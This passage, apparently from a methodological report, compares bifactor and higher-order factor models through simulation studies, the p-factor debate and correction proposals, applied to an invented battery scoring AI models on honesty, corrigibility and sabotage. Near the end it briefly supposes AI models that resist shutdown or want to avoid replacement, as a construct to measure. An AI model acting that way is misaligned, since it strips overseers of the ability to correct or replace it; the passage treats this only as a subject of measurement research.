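| TLI | 227 of 1,000 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| RMSEA | 409 of 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| SRMR | 874 of 1,000 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| AIC | practically all | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| BIC | practically all | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On the first four measures, the bifactor model was most often the sole best-fitting model, even though it was not the true model. The 62% for CFI covers only the roughly 200 of 1,000 samples in which the best models did not tie, so the bifactor model alone had the best CFI in about 12% of all samples. The true model never fit best by SRMR, which has no penalty for extra parameters, but it usually had the best AIC and BIC.

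Cucina and Byle defend their conclusion with these simulations. They cite Morgan and colleagues as finding that a bifactor model comes out best in 64% to 83% of samples when the higher-order model is true, and argue that 165 out of 166 is too many to attribute to bias. Their argument is stronger than they make it, because those percentages include ties, and the bifactor model would win outright much less often if the higher-order model were exactly right. But this only rules out a higher-order model with no omissions. As Cucina and Byle acknowledge, Morgan and colleagues did not simulate unmodeled complexity, so their results don't show how often the bifactor model would win if a few cross-loadings were missing.

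Yang, Spirtes and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Pure Sub-Models for Improved Differentiation of Bi-Factor and Second-Order Models*, extended Murray and Johnson's simulation to many samples. They generated data for 24 tests in four groups from a higher-order model, again with 500 respondents per sample, and added varying numbers of extra links between variables (cross-loadings and correlated residuals). Without these links, the higher-order model had a slightly better BIC on average. Once they added links with strengths between 0.3 and 0.4, the bifactor model had the better BIC, and its lead grew with every further link. With three correlated residuals, the higher-order model had the better BIC until they reached about 0.3. Cucina and Byle report a similar result from Mansolf and Reise's simulations, where BIC was better for the higher-order model when unmodeled complexity was low or moderate,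 and slightly better for the bifactor model when it was high.

Gignac's simulations varied the proportionality of the loadings. The bifactor model's advantage in fit grew as the loading ratios within a group differed more, but when they differed little, TLI was better for the higher-order model. In *On the Distortion of Model Fit*, Molenaar (2016) argued that this pattern should generally be expected, and not only with these two models.

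### Whether omissions explain the real data

Cucina and Byle tested the omission explanation on three large datasets for which they had individual scores. They split each dataset in half, added the links that would most improve fit in the first half, and checked the result in the second. In one military test battery, adding a correlated residual between paragraph comprehension and word knowledge raised the CFI from 0.904 to 0.922 for the higher-order model and from 0.961 to 0.980 for the bifactor model. After all the additions, the bifactor model still fitted better in all three datasets. Cucina and Byle also cite a study by Golay and colleagues, who allowed every test small cross-loadings and still found that the bifactor model fitted better.

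This is the best evidence that omitted links don't fully explain why the bifactor model fits better, but it isn't decisive. Cucina and Byle stopped adding links when the next one improved CFI by 0.01 or less, so they could have left out many weak ones. For the military battery, the software initially listed 140 possible additions to the higher-order model. Yang and colleagues also warn that this kind of search often adds the wrong links, and that one early mistake can lead to others. They prefer to find and drop the affected tests before comparing the models.

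Kan and colleagues also object that the bifactor model does not fit real data well enough to be the true model. They simulated 1,000 datasets from each of three models of the 15 subtests in the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, with 1,425 respondents per dataset. A true bifactor model should fit almost perfectly in samples of this size. In the eight published comparisons they list for Wechsler adult scales, the bifactor model's RMSEA was between 0.035 and 0.063, and the chi-square test rejected the model each time. The published bifactor models are therefore missing something too.

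One of Kan and colleagues' three models was a network with no factors, in which subtests influence one another directly. A larger vocabulary might help a person solve reasoning puzzles, for example, and practice with puzzles might help build vocabulary. In every dataset generated from this network, the bifactor model fit better than the higher-order model on the chi-square difference, AIC and BIC. The fit values also resembled those in the published studies. A network is therefore a plausible alternative to factor models for intelligence tests. The same could be true for AI models if training in one behavior, such as admitting errors, made another behavior easier to learn. As in Thomson's sampling theory, the general factor would then summarize the scores without causing them.

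### Why penalties for extra parameters don't solve the problem

CFI, RMSEA, AIC and BIC all adjust for the number of parameters, but CFI's adjustment is small. Morgan and colleagues give an example with 12 tests in which a bifactor model and a model with eight fewer parameters both have a chi-square of 63.9. The bifactor model's CFI is only slightly lower, at 0.995 compared with 0.997.

AIC adds 2 points per parameter, so with nine tests, the bifactor model's six extra parameters raise its AIC by 12 points. For each parameter, BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of respondents, so the same six parameters raise BIC by 32 points with 200 respondents and 69 points with 100,000. But the chi-square that a given omission adds to the higher-order model grows roughly in proportion to the number of respondents, or about 500-fold over the same range. Even a trivial omission will therefore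 outweigh the penalty if the sample is large enough.

In small samples, BIC makes the opposite mistake. Morgan and colleagues found that when the bifactor model was true, BIC picked the higher-order model in 99% of samples with 12 tests and 200 respondents. Across their whole study, the software failed to find a solution 405 times, always for a bifactor model, and 374 of those failures occurred with 200 respondents. Both problems are likely to be worse for a battery given to a few dozen AI models.

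AIC and BIC also apply the same penalty to every parameter, although some parameters add much more flexibility than others. *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models* (Bonifay, 2016) illustrates this with two equations, y = x + b and y = e^(bx). Each has one parameter, but they fit different sets of points. A model's fitting propensity is its ability to fit many different data patterns, including ones it did not generate. It depends on how the parameters are arranged as well as how many there are.

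Bonifay and Cai measured fitting propensity in a 2017 experiment with random data. They randomly divided 10,000 imaginary respondents among the 128 possible answer patterns for seven yes-or-no items, repeated this 1,000 times, and fitted five models to every dataset. A bifactor model, an exploratory two-factor model, and two models that classify respondents by the skills they have each had 20 parameters. The fifth, a one-factor model, had 21. They then compared fit without any penalty for complexity. If flexibility depended only on the number of parameters, the first four models would have fitted about equally well, and the one-factor model slightly better.

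In *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*, Suh, Bonifay and Cai (2025) report that the exploratory model and the bifactor model had by far the highest fitting propensity, while the one-factor model had the lowest despite its extra parameter. They describe a similar finding by Preacher (2006), who fitted a factor model and a model of correlations over time, each with 11 parameters, to 10,000 random correlation matrices. The factor model fitted well far more often.

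A good fit is weak evidence for a model that would also have fitted most random data. However, the experiment did not include a higher-order model, so it cannot show how much of the bifactor model's advantage over that model comes from the arrangement of its parameters. Another limit is that random answers rarely produce a positive manifold, the pattern that general factors are meant to explain. A larger battery was impractical because the number of answer patterns doubles with every item and exceeds a million at 20 items.

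Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* that counting parameters doesn't fully capture a model's complexity. They also quote Dunn's principle that fit can decide between models only if the models are equally able to fit data in general. The bifactor and higher-order models don't meet this condition, because the higher-order model has a proportionality constraint that almost any small omission from the model violates, and the bifactor model's extra parameters remove that constraint.

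In the wording example, the true model is the higher-order model plus one correlated residual. It fits perfectly with five fewer parameters than the bifactor model, so AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters, would choose it if the analyst included it in the comparison. Analysts usually don't include it, which is why Kan and colleagues object to calling the problem bias in the indices. When the true higher-order model was among their candidates, AIC wrongly chose the bifactor model in 3.3% of datasets and BIC never did.

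### Better fit does not mean a larger general factor

The bifactor and higher-order models both contain a general factor, so comparing them assumes that one exists. Cucina and Byle said they left out the correlated-factors model because it has no general factor. A good fit also does not show that a general factor exists. Morgan and colleagues generated data from correlated factors, with 12 tests and 800 respondents, and the bifactor model still had an average CFI of 0.993 and an RMSEA of 0.025.

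A better fit for the bifactor model does not mean that the general factor is larger. In the original invented battery, the higher-order model is exactly right and BIC will usually choose it, yet omega-hierarchical is 0.73. Suppose instead that the three tests in each group have general loadings of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and that all the group loadings are 0.6. The ratio of general to group loading now varies widely within each group, so the bifactor model will fit better in any large sample. But omega-hierarchical is only 0.34, and the general factor accounts for 24% of the common variance. A researcher looking for a general goal would learn more from these two values than from the bifactor model's better fit.

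In a higher-order model, the size of the general factor depends on how strongly the group factors load on it. Cucina and Byle write that when a group factor's loading on the general factor exceeds 0.50, the general factor explains more variance in the tests than the rest of the group factor does. Shares of variance are squared loadings, however, so the threshold is √0.5, or about 0.71. At a loading of 0.50, the general factor accounts for only a quarter of the group factor's variance.

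Small omissions can determine which model fits better while hardly changing the estimated size of the general factor. In the cross-loading example, the true omega-hierarchical is 0.74, and the estimate from the bifactor loadings is 0.75.

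## The dispute over a general factor of mental disorder

People who have had one mental disorder are more likely than others to have or develop almost any other. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2014) proposed in *The p Factor* that a single disposition accounts for much of this overlap. They named it p, after g, the general factor of intelligence. This work is the closest parallel in human research to inferring a general goal from AI behavior. In both cases, the tests record many kinds of harmful or undesirable behavior, the scores all correlate positively, and researchers disagree about whether one disposition is responsible.

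### How researchers arrived at p

The data came from the Dunedin Study, which has followed about 1,000 people born in the New Zealand city in the early 1970s. Interviewers asked them at several ages between 18 and 38 about symptoms of disorders ranging from tobacco dependence to schizophrenia. In the 1990s, members of the same team had tested a one-factor model of the cohort's disorders and rejected it in favor of two correlated factors, internalizing (depression, anxiety, phobias) and externalizing (conduct disorder, substance dependence). Including psychotic symptoms later led to a third factor, thought disorder.

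*The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023) reports that the three factors were highly correlated, at about 0.5 to 0.8. The Dunedin team therefore tried a higher-order model, but the software could not find a proper solution. While the team hesitated, Lahey and colleagues (2012) published a bifactor model of disorders in American adults, and the Dunedin team then fitted one too. It fitted better than the three correlated factors, but the tests that had loaded strongly on thought disorder now loaded only on p. The team dropped that group factor, leaving a final model with p, internalizing and externalizing.

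### A simulation with a known answer

Bifactor models soon became popular in this field. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, found 56 studies from 2010 to October 2017 that compared a bifactor model with correlated factors on data about mental disorders. The bifactor model fit better in 95% of them. Murray and Johnson had already shown with simulated intelligence tests that this better fit can be misleading, and Greene and colleagues ran a much larger simulation for mental disorders.

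Their true model had three correlated factors: distress and fear, with three tests each, and externalizing, with five. The loadings came from Lahey and colleagues' analysis of a survey of 43,093 American adults. Because there were only three groups, a higher-order model would have fitted exactly as well as the correlated factors. In most conditions, Greene and colleagues added one link to the true model and left it out of both models they fitted:

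- a cross-loading, with panic disorder loading on distress as well as fear
- a correlated residual between groups, linking one distress test with one fear test
- a correlated residual within a group, linking two of the externalizing tests

Each link had a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and the samples ranged from 500 to 40,000 respondents. Links in real data can be stronger. One study that Greene and colleagues cite needed a correlated residual of 0.8 between alcohol and drug use disorders.

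Greene and colleagues ran every condition with two kinds of data. For skewed symptom counts they used robust maximum likelihood, which corrects for non-normal scores. For yes-or-no diagnoses they used WLSMV, a weighted least-squares method that starts from tetrachoric correlations. With 500 samples per condition, this came to 180,000 fitted models. For the symptom counts, the table shows the number of conditions in which the bifactor model had the better average value, based on the averages they published.

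| Link missing from both fitted models | Conditions | CFI | RMSEA | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-loading | 27 | 14 | 23 | 5 |
| Correlated residual between groups | 27 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Correlated residual within a group | 27 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the remaining CFI values were ties. CFI favored the correlated factors in only 9 of the 90 conditions, all of which had the strongest link within a group. AIC favored the bifactor model in nearly every condition where the missing link connected two groups. BIC did best, and its errors occurred with strong links and large samples. With a residual of 0.5 between groups, it favored the bifactor model by 26 points at 2,000 respondents and by 1,171 points at 40,000.

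RMSEA was right in all 27 conditions with a link inside a group, even though the bifactor model absorbed such a link completely in the previous section's wording example. This is probably because the groups differ in size. Three group loadings can match three correlations, but the externalizing group has five loadings and ten correlations, so the bifactor model has much less room to adjust. If the link had been between two of the three distress tests, RMSEA might well have been wrong.

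The results for yes-or-no diagnoses were worse. AIC and BIC are not available with WLSMV, and the other indices mostly showed a tie or favored the bifactor model. None of them favored the correlated-factors model in 95% of samples in any condition, the standard Greene and colleagues had set for a useful index.

However, the bifactor model's advantage was often tiny. Its TLI was not better by 0.010 or more in any condition, a threshold Gignac had proposed for a practically important difference.

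The smallest samples Greene and colleagues simulated had 500 respondents. With yes-or-no data and no missing link, the software failed to fit the bifactor model in 200 of 500 such samples. The published averages leave out these failures, so for small samples the two models' averages come from partly different data.

### Whether the indices are biased

Whenever Greene and colleagues added a link, both of the models they fitted were wrong. Bader and Moshagen (2022) based their reply, *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias, But a Propensity Toward Selecting the Best Model*, on this point. They calculated how far each model's predictions were from the true correlations, without sampling error, and found that the bifactor model was closer when a link was missing. They argued that the indices were therefore not biased, because they had correctly identified the better approximation. On this account,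 the growing preference for the bifactor model in larger samples is an improvement, because the indices identify the closer model more reliably with more data.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear. Researchers with real data always choose among models that are wrong in some respect, and Bader and Moshagen see no reasonable statistical basis for that choice except the discrepancy that remains between model and data. Part of the simulation supports them. With symptom counts and a missing link inside the externalizing group, RMSEA favored the correlated-factors model every time, whereas an index biased toward bifactor models should have favored the bifactor model there too. The results for yes-or-no diagnoses do not provide this support. With the same link missing, the indices either tied or favored the bifactor model, and all of them favored it when the link was strongest.

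Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality in Quantitative Psychopathology*, accept the mathematics but not the conclusion. They use "bias" in two senses. In the first, the indices predictably score the bifactor model better than simpler models nested in it once enough unmodeled links are present. In the second, researchers who rely on those scores draw doubtful conclusions about which theory is right. In the view of Greene and colleagues, the bifactor model reproduced the data better without recovering the structure that generated them. They point out that an exploratory model with ten factors for the eleven tests would fit the data better than any of the models under discussion but would be uninformative.

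The ten-factor example is a good argument against choosing a model by closeness alone. It is a weaker one against Bader and Moshagen's full position, which also allows for parsimony, because AIC and BIC would penalize the extra parameters. Greene and colleagues answer that these penalties depend on the number of parameters and ignore fitting propensity. They also concede a weakness in their simulation, which is that its true models had almost none of the small links that fill real data.

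The two sides therefore agree about the numbers but disagree about what makes a model best. Bader and Moshagen want the model that most closely approximates the correlations, while Greene and colleagues want the one that describes the process that generated them. The first standard is sensible for someone who only needs to predict the correlations in a new sample from the same population, and "bias" is a poor word for an index that meets it. A researcher who claims that one disposition causes many kinds of behavior needs the second standard. In the simulation, the bifactor model approximated the correlations more closely by treating a link between two tests as if all eleven shared it, and the same error could make a few local similarities look like evidence for a general goal.

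Later work has narrowed the disagreement slightly. Bader and Moshagen themselves studied fitting propensity in *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025). Bonifay and colleagues are more critical, writing that p appears to be one of the "cherished models" that Preacher warned researchers they might have to give up if those models succeeded more because of fitting propensity than insight.

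### Why group factors disappear

Results like the missing thought disorder factor in the Dunedin model are common. In *Anomalous Results in G-Factor Models*, Eid, Geiser and colleagues note that many applications of bifactor and similar models produce group factors that vanish and loadings that follow no sensible pattern. They argue that researchers should expect this because the models assume a kind of sampling that most studies don't use.

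The models suit studies that sample at two levels. Suppose a researcher selects employees at random, then randomly selects a few of each employee's colleagues to rate that employee. The general factor is then clearly defined as the average rating an employee would get from all possible colleagues, and a group factor is one colleague's departure from that average. The colleagues are interchangeable, so there is no reason for the departures to correlate with the average or with one another.

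Researchers choose internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder because they differ, rather than drawing them at random from a larger set of interchangeable groups. The same is true of honesty, corrigibility and sabotage. One could still define the general factor as the average of the three groups in a set, but each respondent's three departures from that average would then add up to zero. If the departures had equal variance, they would correlate at −0.5 with one another, while the standard bifactor model requires them to be uncorrelated.

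When the groups are fixed, a group factor's survival can depend on tests outside the group. The 2023 study by Caspi and colleagues provides figures for a worked example. They fitted several models to 12 symptom scores from a British study of twins, 2,066 of whom took part at age 18. Internalizing correlated at 0.69 with thought disorder and, going by the higher-order loadings, at about 0.54 with externalizing. Externalizing and thought disorder correlated at 0.48. In a higher-order model with three groups, the squared loading of internalizing on p is

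(0.54 × 0.69) / 0.48 = 0.78

so the loading is 0.88, and only 22% of the variance in internalizing is left for a group factor. Accordingly, when Caspi and colleagues fitted a bifactor model, loadings on the internalizing group factor averaged just 0.23, and none was statistically significant.

If externalizing and thought disorder correlated at 0.37 instead of 0.48, and everything else stayed the same, the squared loading would be 1. The internalizing group factor would then vanish, even though no correlation involving an internalizing test had changed. At any lower correlation, the loading would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the software would report an error or an improper solution.

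The disappearance also changes the meaning of the general factor, which must then account for everything the tests in that group share. Greene and colleagues argue that this happened in both founding studies, where the general factor unintentionally represented distress in Lahey and colleagues' study and thought disorder in the Dunedin study. They call the later idea that p reflects disordered thought largely tautological. The same could happen with AI models. If the honesty group factor vanished from a battery, a researcher might report a general goal that was mostly honesty. Some methodologists now deliberately leave out one group factor, an approach called the bifactor S-1 model, so that the general factor at least has a known meaning.

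### Whether p is stable

Researchers still disagree about what p is. *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five theories: a tendency to negative emotion, impulsive reactions to emotion, disordered thought, low cognitive functioning, and impairment in daily life. Researchers had mostly inferred these theories from the pattern of loadings, in studies that covered different sets of diagnoses.

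In 2023, Caspi and colleagues responded to the dispute by no longer using fit as their main argument. They estimated p from the twin data with a one-factor model, a higher-order model and five versions of the bifactor model to see whether it stayed the same. Scores from the one-factor, higher-order and standard bifactor models correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Across the five bifactor versions, omega-hierarchical ranged from 0.62 to 0.68 and ECV from 0.48 to 0.61. The standard version, at 0.65 and 0.55, falls short of both benchmarks that Reise and colleagues suggested for a battery like this one, in which 71% of the correlations are between groups. Caspi and colleagues conclude that p dominates the total score, but that the symptoms measure more than one thing.

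The agreement was weaker for the best-fitting version, which let the group factors correlate and raised CFI from 0.94 to 0.97. The average loading on p rose from 0.34 to 0.52 for the externalizing tests and fell from 0.53 to 0.35 for the internalizing tests. Scores from this version correlated at 0.80 with those from the standard bifactor model and at 0.69 with those from a version without a thought disorder group factor.

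Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each version of p is roughly a weighted sum of the same 12 scores, with nearly all the weights positive. Such sums correlate highly whether or not anything causes the scores to go together. Caspi and colleagues report very similar results when they related a simple sum of symptoms, instead of p, to other variables.

A harder test is to change the set of measures. Greene and colleagues describe a study in which Watts and colleagues (2020) fitted bifactor models to 15 measures of mental disorder, removing a different measure from the general factor each time. If the factor were general, removing one of the 15 should have made little difference. Instead, the correlations Watts and colleagues used to compare the resulting general factors ranged from about −0.9 to 0.9. A factor's sign is partly conventional, so the negative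 values need not mean that its content was reversed, but Greene and colleagues describe the overall agreement as poor.

These findings are compatible because Caspi and colleagues changed the model but kept the same tests, while Watts and colleagues changed the tests. Caspi and colleagues cautiously conclude that p will be similar "if the sample and content are the same". For a general goal, changing the tests is the more important check, because the hypothesis concerns a disposition that should influence results on any suitable set of tests, including ones nobody has written yet.

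### What p predicts

If p is real, it should also be related to things outside the battery, and in the twin study it was. Young adults with higher p scores had more mental illness in the family, poorer childhoods, lower IQ at age 5, less self-control as children, more experience of maltreatment and more inflammation. These associations were much the same whichever model was used to calculate the scores.

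But the associations with outside variables were also similar for internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder separately, with a few exceptions such as self-control, which was more closely related to externalizing. Once Caspi and colleagues controlled for these three dimensions, the associations between p and the outside variables fell to between −0.01 and 0.02. They take this as a sign that p is a compact summary of the other three. It also means that p added nothing to what the three dimensions already predicted. A single disposition could produce this pattern, but so could maltreatment that made each kind of disorder more likely by a separate route, much as one developer's training might improve several behaviors separately.

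Researchers sometimes try to settle such questions by using the general and group factors together to predict an outcome. Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018), in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, warn that these models can be unidentified, meaning that different sets of effects fit the data equally well. The invented nine-test battery, with general loadings of 0.60 and group loadings of 0.53, has this problem. Suppose all nine tests correlate at 0.30 with an AI model's safety record after release. The general factor might correlate at 0.50 with the record and the group factors not at all, since 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. Or the general factor might not correlate with the record, and each of the three group factors might correlate at 0.57 with it, since 0.53 × 0.57 is also about 0.30. Testing more AI models would not show which is true, because both explanations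 predict the same correlations.

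## Proposals to correct for the bifactor model's advantage

Murray and Johnson advised researchers not to choose between bifactor and higher-order models by comparing their fit. Other methodologists have tried to make the comparison fairer or to give the general factor a clearer meaning. Of the six proposals below, four concern the models and the tests, and two concern the respondents as a possible source of the bifactor model's advantage.

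### Measuring how easily each model fits

Bonifay and colleagues suggest that researchers use the R package ockhamSEM to measure the fitting propensity of their candidate models by fitting each one to thousands of random correlation matrices.

In their own experiment, they drew 10,000 correlation matrices for 16 tests at random from all possible ones and fitted seven models to each. The models in each comparison had the same number of free parameters, so one could fit more matrices than another only because of how its parameters were arranged. The table shows how often each model's misfit fell below a fixed threshold. The threshold was arbitrary, but a different one would not have changed the rankings.

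| Comparison | Model | Free parameters | Random matrices fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bifactor, three group factors | 48 | 41.7% |
| 1 | Bifactor, four group factors | 48 | 35.0% |
| 1 | Bifactor, five group factors | 48 | 29.6% |
| 2 | Bifactor, one test loading only on the general factor | 47 | 31.4% |
| 2 | Exploratory two-factor | 47 | 43.5% |
| 3 | Five correlated factors | 42 | 23–26% |
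| 3 | Bifactor S-1 | 42 | 23–26% |

Bifactor models with fewer group factors fitted more of the matrices because larger groups contain more pairs of tests whose correlations a group factor can adjust. With three groups, 35 of the 120 pairs are within a group, and with five groups only 18 are. The remaining pairs are the uncontaminated correlations that PUC counts, so a battery with many small groups has a high PUC and fewer correlations that the group factors can adjust.

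Bader and Moshagen ran a similar experiment with three million matrices but found no sign that bifactor models are more flexible than their number of parameters suggests. They concluded that RMSEA and TLI, which adjust for that number, allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that the models in that experiment had different numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of how the parameters are arranged. They also criticize Bader and Moshagen for using only matrices with positive correlations, and for dropping a matrix whenever the software failed to fit any one of the models to it. Dropping these matrices removed about 33% of those with 9 tests, 62% of those with 16 and 78% of those with 30.

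Restricting the matrices to positive correlations seems reasonable for a battery that already shows a positive manifold. Dropping matrices is a bigger problem, because the ones the software can't fit may differ from the rest. Bonifay and colleagues avoided this by allowing the software ten times the usual number of attempts and then accepting its last estimate.

Neither experiment settles the choice between a bifactor and a higher-order model. Bonifay and colleagues did not test a higher-order model, which always has fewer parameters than a bifactor model with the same groups of tests. Random matrices also poorly represent the most likely rival explanation, a higher-order structure with a few omitted links. A researcher could adapt the method by simulating data from the fitted higher-order model with small random links added, and counting how often the bifactor model's advantage in fit is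 at least as large as in the real data.

The original procedure needs only a list of the tests and their groups, so a researcher could run it before testing any AI models.

### Searching for tests without extra links

Yang and colleagues proposed removing the tests that cause the trouble. They call a test pure if it measures only one group factor and has no separate link with another test. Their search uses the tetrads that Mansolf and Reise analyzed. With tests 1, 2 and 3 from one group and test 4 from another, the higher-order model requires r₁₂ × r₃₄ to equal r₁₃ × r₂₄. In the bifactor model, the difference between the two products is

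r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = a₄b₁(a₃b₂ − a₂b₃)

Suppose tests 1, 2 and 3 have general loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and group loadings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, while test 4 has a general loading of 0.6.

1. r₁₂ is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and r₃₄ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Their product is 0.171.
2. r₁₃ is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and r₂₄ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Their product is 0.191.
3. The third way of pairing the four tests, r₂₃ × r₁₄, gives 0.60 × 0.42 = 0.252.

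A higher-order model requires all three products to be equal, so no pure higher-order model could have produced these correlations.

Yang and colleagues turn this test into a procedure:

1. An algorithm called Find One Factor Clusters looks for sets of tests that satisfy these equalities, within sampling error, whenever at least three of the four tests come from the same set.
2. The researcher drops every test that the algorithm leaves out of all the sets, and groups the remaining tests by their content.
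3. The researcher fits both models to the remaining tests and chooses the one with the lower BIC. If too few tests remain, the researcher rejects the higher-order model.

BIC had favored the bifactor model on simulated data from higher-order models with extra links. After the search, BIC favored the higher-order model on the same data, although that model's lead shrank toward zero as the number of links grew. The chi-square difference between the models was not significant even with 20 links. The search worked best when a few tests had most of the links.

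Part of this success may come from having fewer tests, which makes any difference between the models harder to detect. The algorithm also removed too many tests. When there were few links to find, most of the tests it removed were pure.

A more serious concern is that the procedure keeps the tests that satisfy the higher-order model's constraint and then checks whether that model fits them. Rejecting the model when too few tests remain is a safeguard, but Yang and colleagues let the researcher decide how many is too few, and they didn't simulate data from a true bifactor model to see how well the safeguard works. The search could also discard the most interesting tests in an AI battery. If a goal directly affects one honesty test, the constraint fails and the algorithm may drop that test.

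Small samples make the search nearly useless. In the worked example, the first two products differ by 0.020, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.09 with 24 respondents and still about 0.02 with 500. The largest gap, between 0.171 and 0.252, would be easy to detect with 500 respondents but not with 24. A search based on 24 AI models would therefore keep most impure tests, and the comparison would be no fairer than before. The algorithm's guarantee also requires at least three pure tests in each group, so a group needs extra tests if any are to be removed, and the invented nine-test battery has none.

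### Allowing small cross-loadings

An analyst can also keep all the tests and include the cross-loadings in both models. In the nine-test battery, each test could load on two group factors besides its own, which makes 18 possible cross-loadings. Estimating all of them freely would use up the bifactor model's 18 degrees of freedom, leaving none to test its fit. Analysts avoid this problem by using exploratory bifactor rotation or Bayesian estimation.

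In the exploratory approach, the analyst estimates every test's loading on every factor before rotating, so cross-loadings no longer have to be zero. But rotation never changes how well a solution fits. One general factor and three group factors reproduce the correlations exactly as well as the same four factors rotated so that none of them is general. Fit therefore cannot show whether a general factor exists, and the rotated loadings show only what one would look like if it did.

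In Bayesian estimation, the analyst still specifies the groups but no longer fixes the cross-loadings at zero. Instead, each cross-loading gets a prior distribution, which describes the values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. For instance, a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 puts about 95% of the probability between −0.2 and 0.2. The estimate can still move away from zero if the data support it.

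How far it moves depends on the number of respondents. Suppose a cross-loading would be 0.20 if the analyst estimated it from the data alone. With about 24 respondents its standard error might be 0.20, and the Bayesian estimate would be roughly

0.20 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20²) = 0.04

With 500 respondents, the standard error might be 0.045, and the estimate would be 0.17. In a small sample, the prior therefore shrinks the cross-loadings almost to zero, and most of the problem that the method is meant to correct remains.

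Bayesian estimation has not settled the dispute over intelligence tests. The Swiss study that Cucina and Byle cite applied it to 249 children's scores on the WISC-IV, a Wechsler test for children, and the results favored the bifactor model. Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) preferred a higher-order model for the next edition, the WISC-V, after modeling small cross-loadings. The two studies used different editions and different children, so both analyses could be right, but allowing small cross-loadings won't always favor the same model.

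### Letting one group define the general factor

The psychologist Michael Eid and his colleagues proposed the bifactor S-1 model in 2017. The analyst chooses one group of tests as the reference and gives it no group factor. The general factor is whatever the reference tests have in common, and each other group factor is what the tests in its group share that the reference tests cannot predict. These group factors may correlate with one another.

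If honesty is the reference group in the invented battery, the honesty tests have general loadings of 0.80. The corrigibility and sabotage tests have general loadings of 0.80 × 0.5625 = 0.45 and group loadings of 0.66. The corrigibility and sabotage factors correlate at 0.36, which is the correlation between those two groups after accounting for honesty. Omega-hierarchical is 0.65 instead of 0.73, and ECV is 0.54 instead of 0.56.

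This general factor has a clear meaning, but it is just honesty. If the three groups were unrelated, the honesty tests would still have general loadings of 0.80 and all the other general loadings would be zero, but omega-hierarchical would still be 0.28. An analyst who uses the S-1 model to look for a general goal therefore has to examine the general loadings outside the reference group.

The S-1 model solves the prediction problem that Eid and colleagues described, in which all nine tests correlated at 0.30 with an AI model's safety record. The honesty tests load only on the general factor, so that factor's correlation with the record must be 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. Each remaining group factor then correlates at 0.20 with the record.

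The S-1 model only partly removes the bifactor model's advantage in fit. For nine tests in three groups, it has 25 parameters, compared with 27 for the bifactor model and 21 for the correlated-factors model. It has four more than the correlated-factors model because the ratio of group to general loading can still differ from test to test in the two groups outside the reference group. In the experiment by Bonifay and colleagues, the S-1 and correlated-factors models fitted random matrices about equally often. But the S-1 model had only two group factors and seven reference tests, while the correlated-factors model had five factors, so both had 42 parameters. The result doesn't apply when the two models have the same groups.

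A researcher with a theory about a particular goal could use the S-1 model to test it. If the theory is that some AI models want to avoid being replaced, tests of resistance to shutdown would be the natural reference group. If the honesty and sabotage tests also loaded substantially on the general factor, in the predicted directions, that would show that whatever drives resistance to shutdown is related to other behavior. The researcher has to choose the reference group before seeing the results, because a different choice gives a different general factor.

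### Checking individual respondents

A model can also fit better because it handles a few unusual respondents better. Bonifay and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Reise and co-authors that a bifactor model may have an advantage because it can "better accommodate implausible, possibly invalid, response patterns". Yang and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 people answering at random in a sample of several hundred might determine which model fits better.

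An analyst can check whether a few respondents account for the bifactor model's advantage in fit by calculating each respondent's log-likelihood under the bifactor and higher-order models. The difference between the two is that respondent's contribution to the advantage. If the advantage is spread across the sample, the bifactor model's extra loadings describe something common to many respondents. If a handful of respondents account for nearly all of it, the analyst should look at their answers before drawing conclusions about the structure of the battery.

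A single AI model can have a large effect on the correlations in a small table. With 24 respondents, an AI model that scores 1.55 standard deviations above average on two tests contributes 1.55² / 24 = 0.10 to their correlation. Similar wording had an equally large effect in the earlier example, and that was enough to make the bifactor model fit better. With 500 respondents, the same AI model would contribute only 0.005.

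An AI model might refuse every request in the battery or give answers in a format that the scoring program misreads. To check whether the result depends on a single AI model, the researcher can repeat the analysis 24 times, leaving out a different one each time. If one omission reverses the result, the researcher should read that AI model's transcripts and exclude it only for a reason unrelated to which statistical model it favors.

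### Separating developers from their AI models

Grouping among respondents can also produce a bifactor pattern. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher studied data in which respondents belong to clusters, such as students in schools. One factor may describe how schools differ, while several correlated factors describe how students differ within a school. An analyst who ignores the schools may mistake this for a bifactor structure and treat the school-level factor as a trait of individual students.

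They simulated 7,500 respondents in 250 clusters with 24 tests. A single factor described the differences between clusters, and four correlated factors described the differences within them. When they fitted a bifactor model without accounting for the clusters, its general loadings were typically too high and its group loadings too low. The table gives average standardized loadings for some of the conditions. The last column, calculated from the simulation's settings, is the share of the correlation between tests in different groups that comes from differences between clusters.

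| Test variance between clusters | Correlation of factors within clusters | General loading | Group loading | Share due to clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 55% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 38% |

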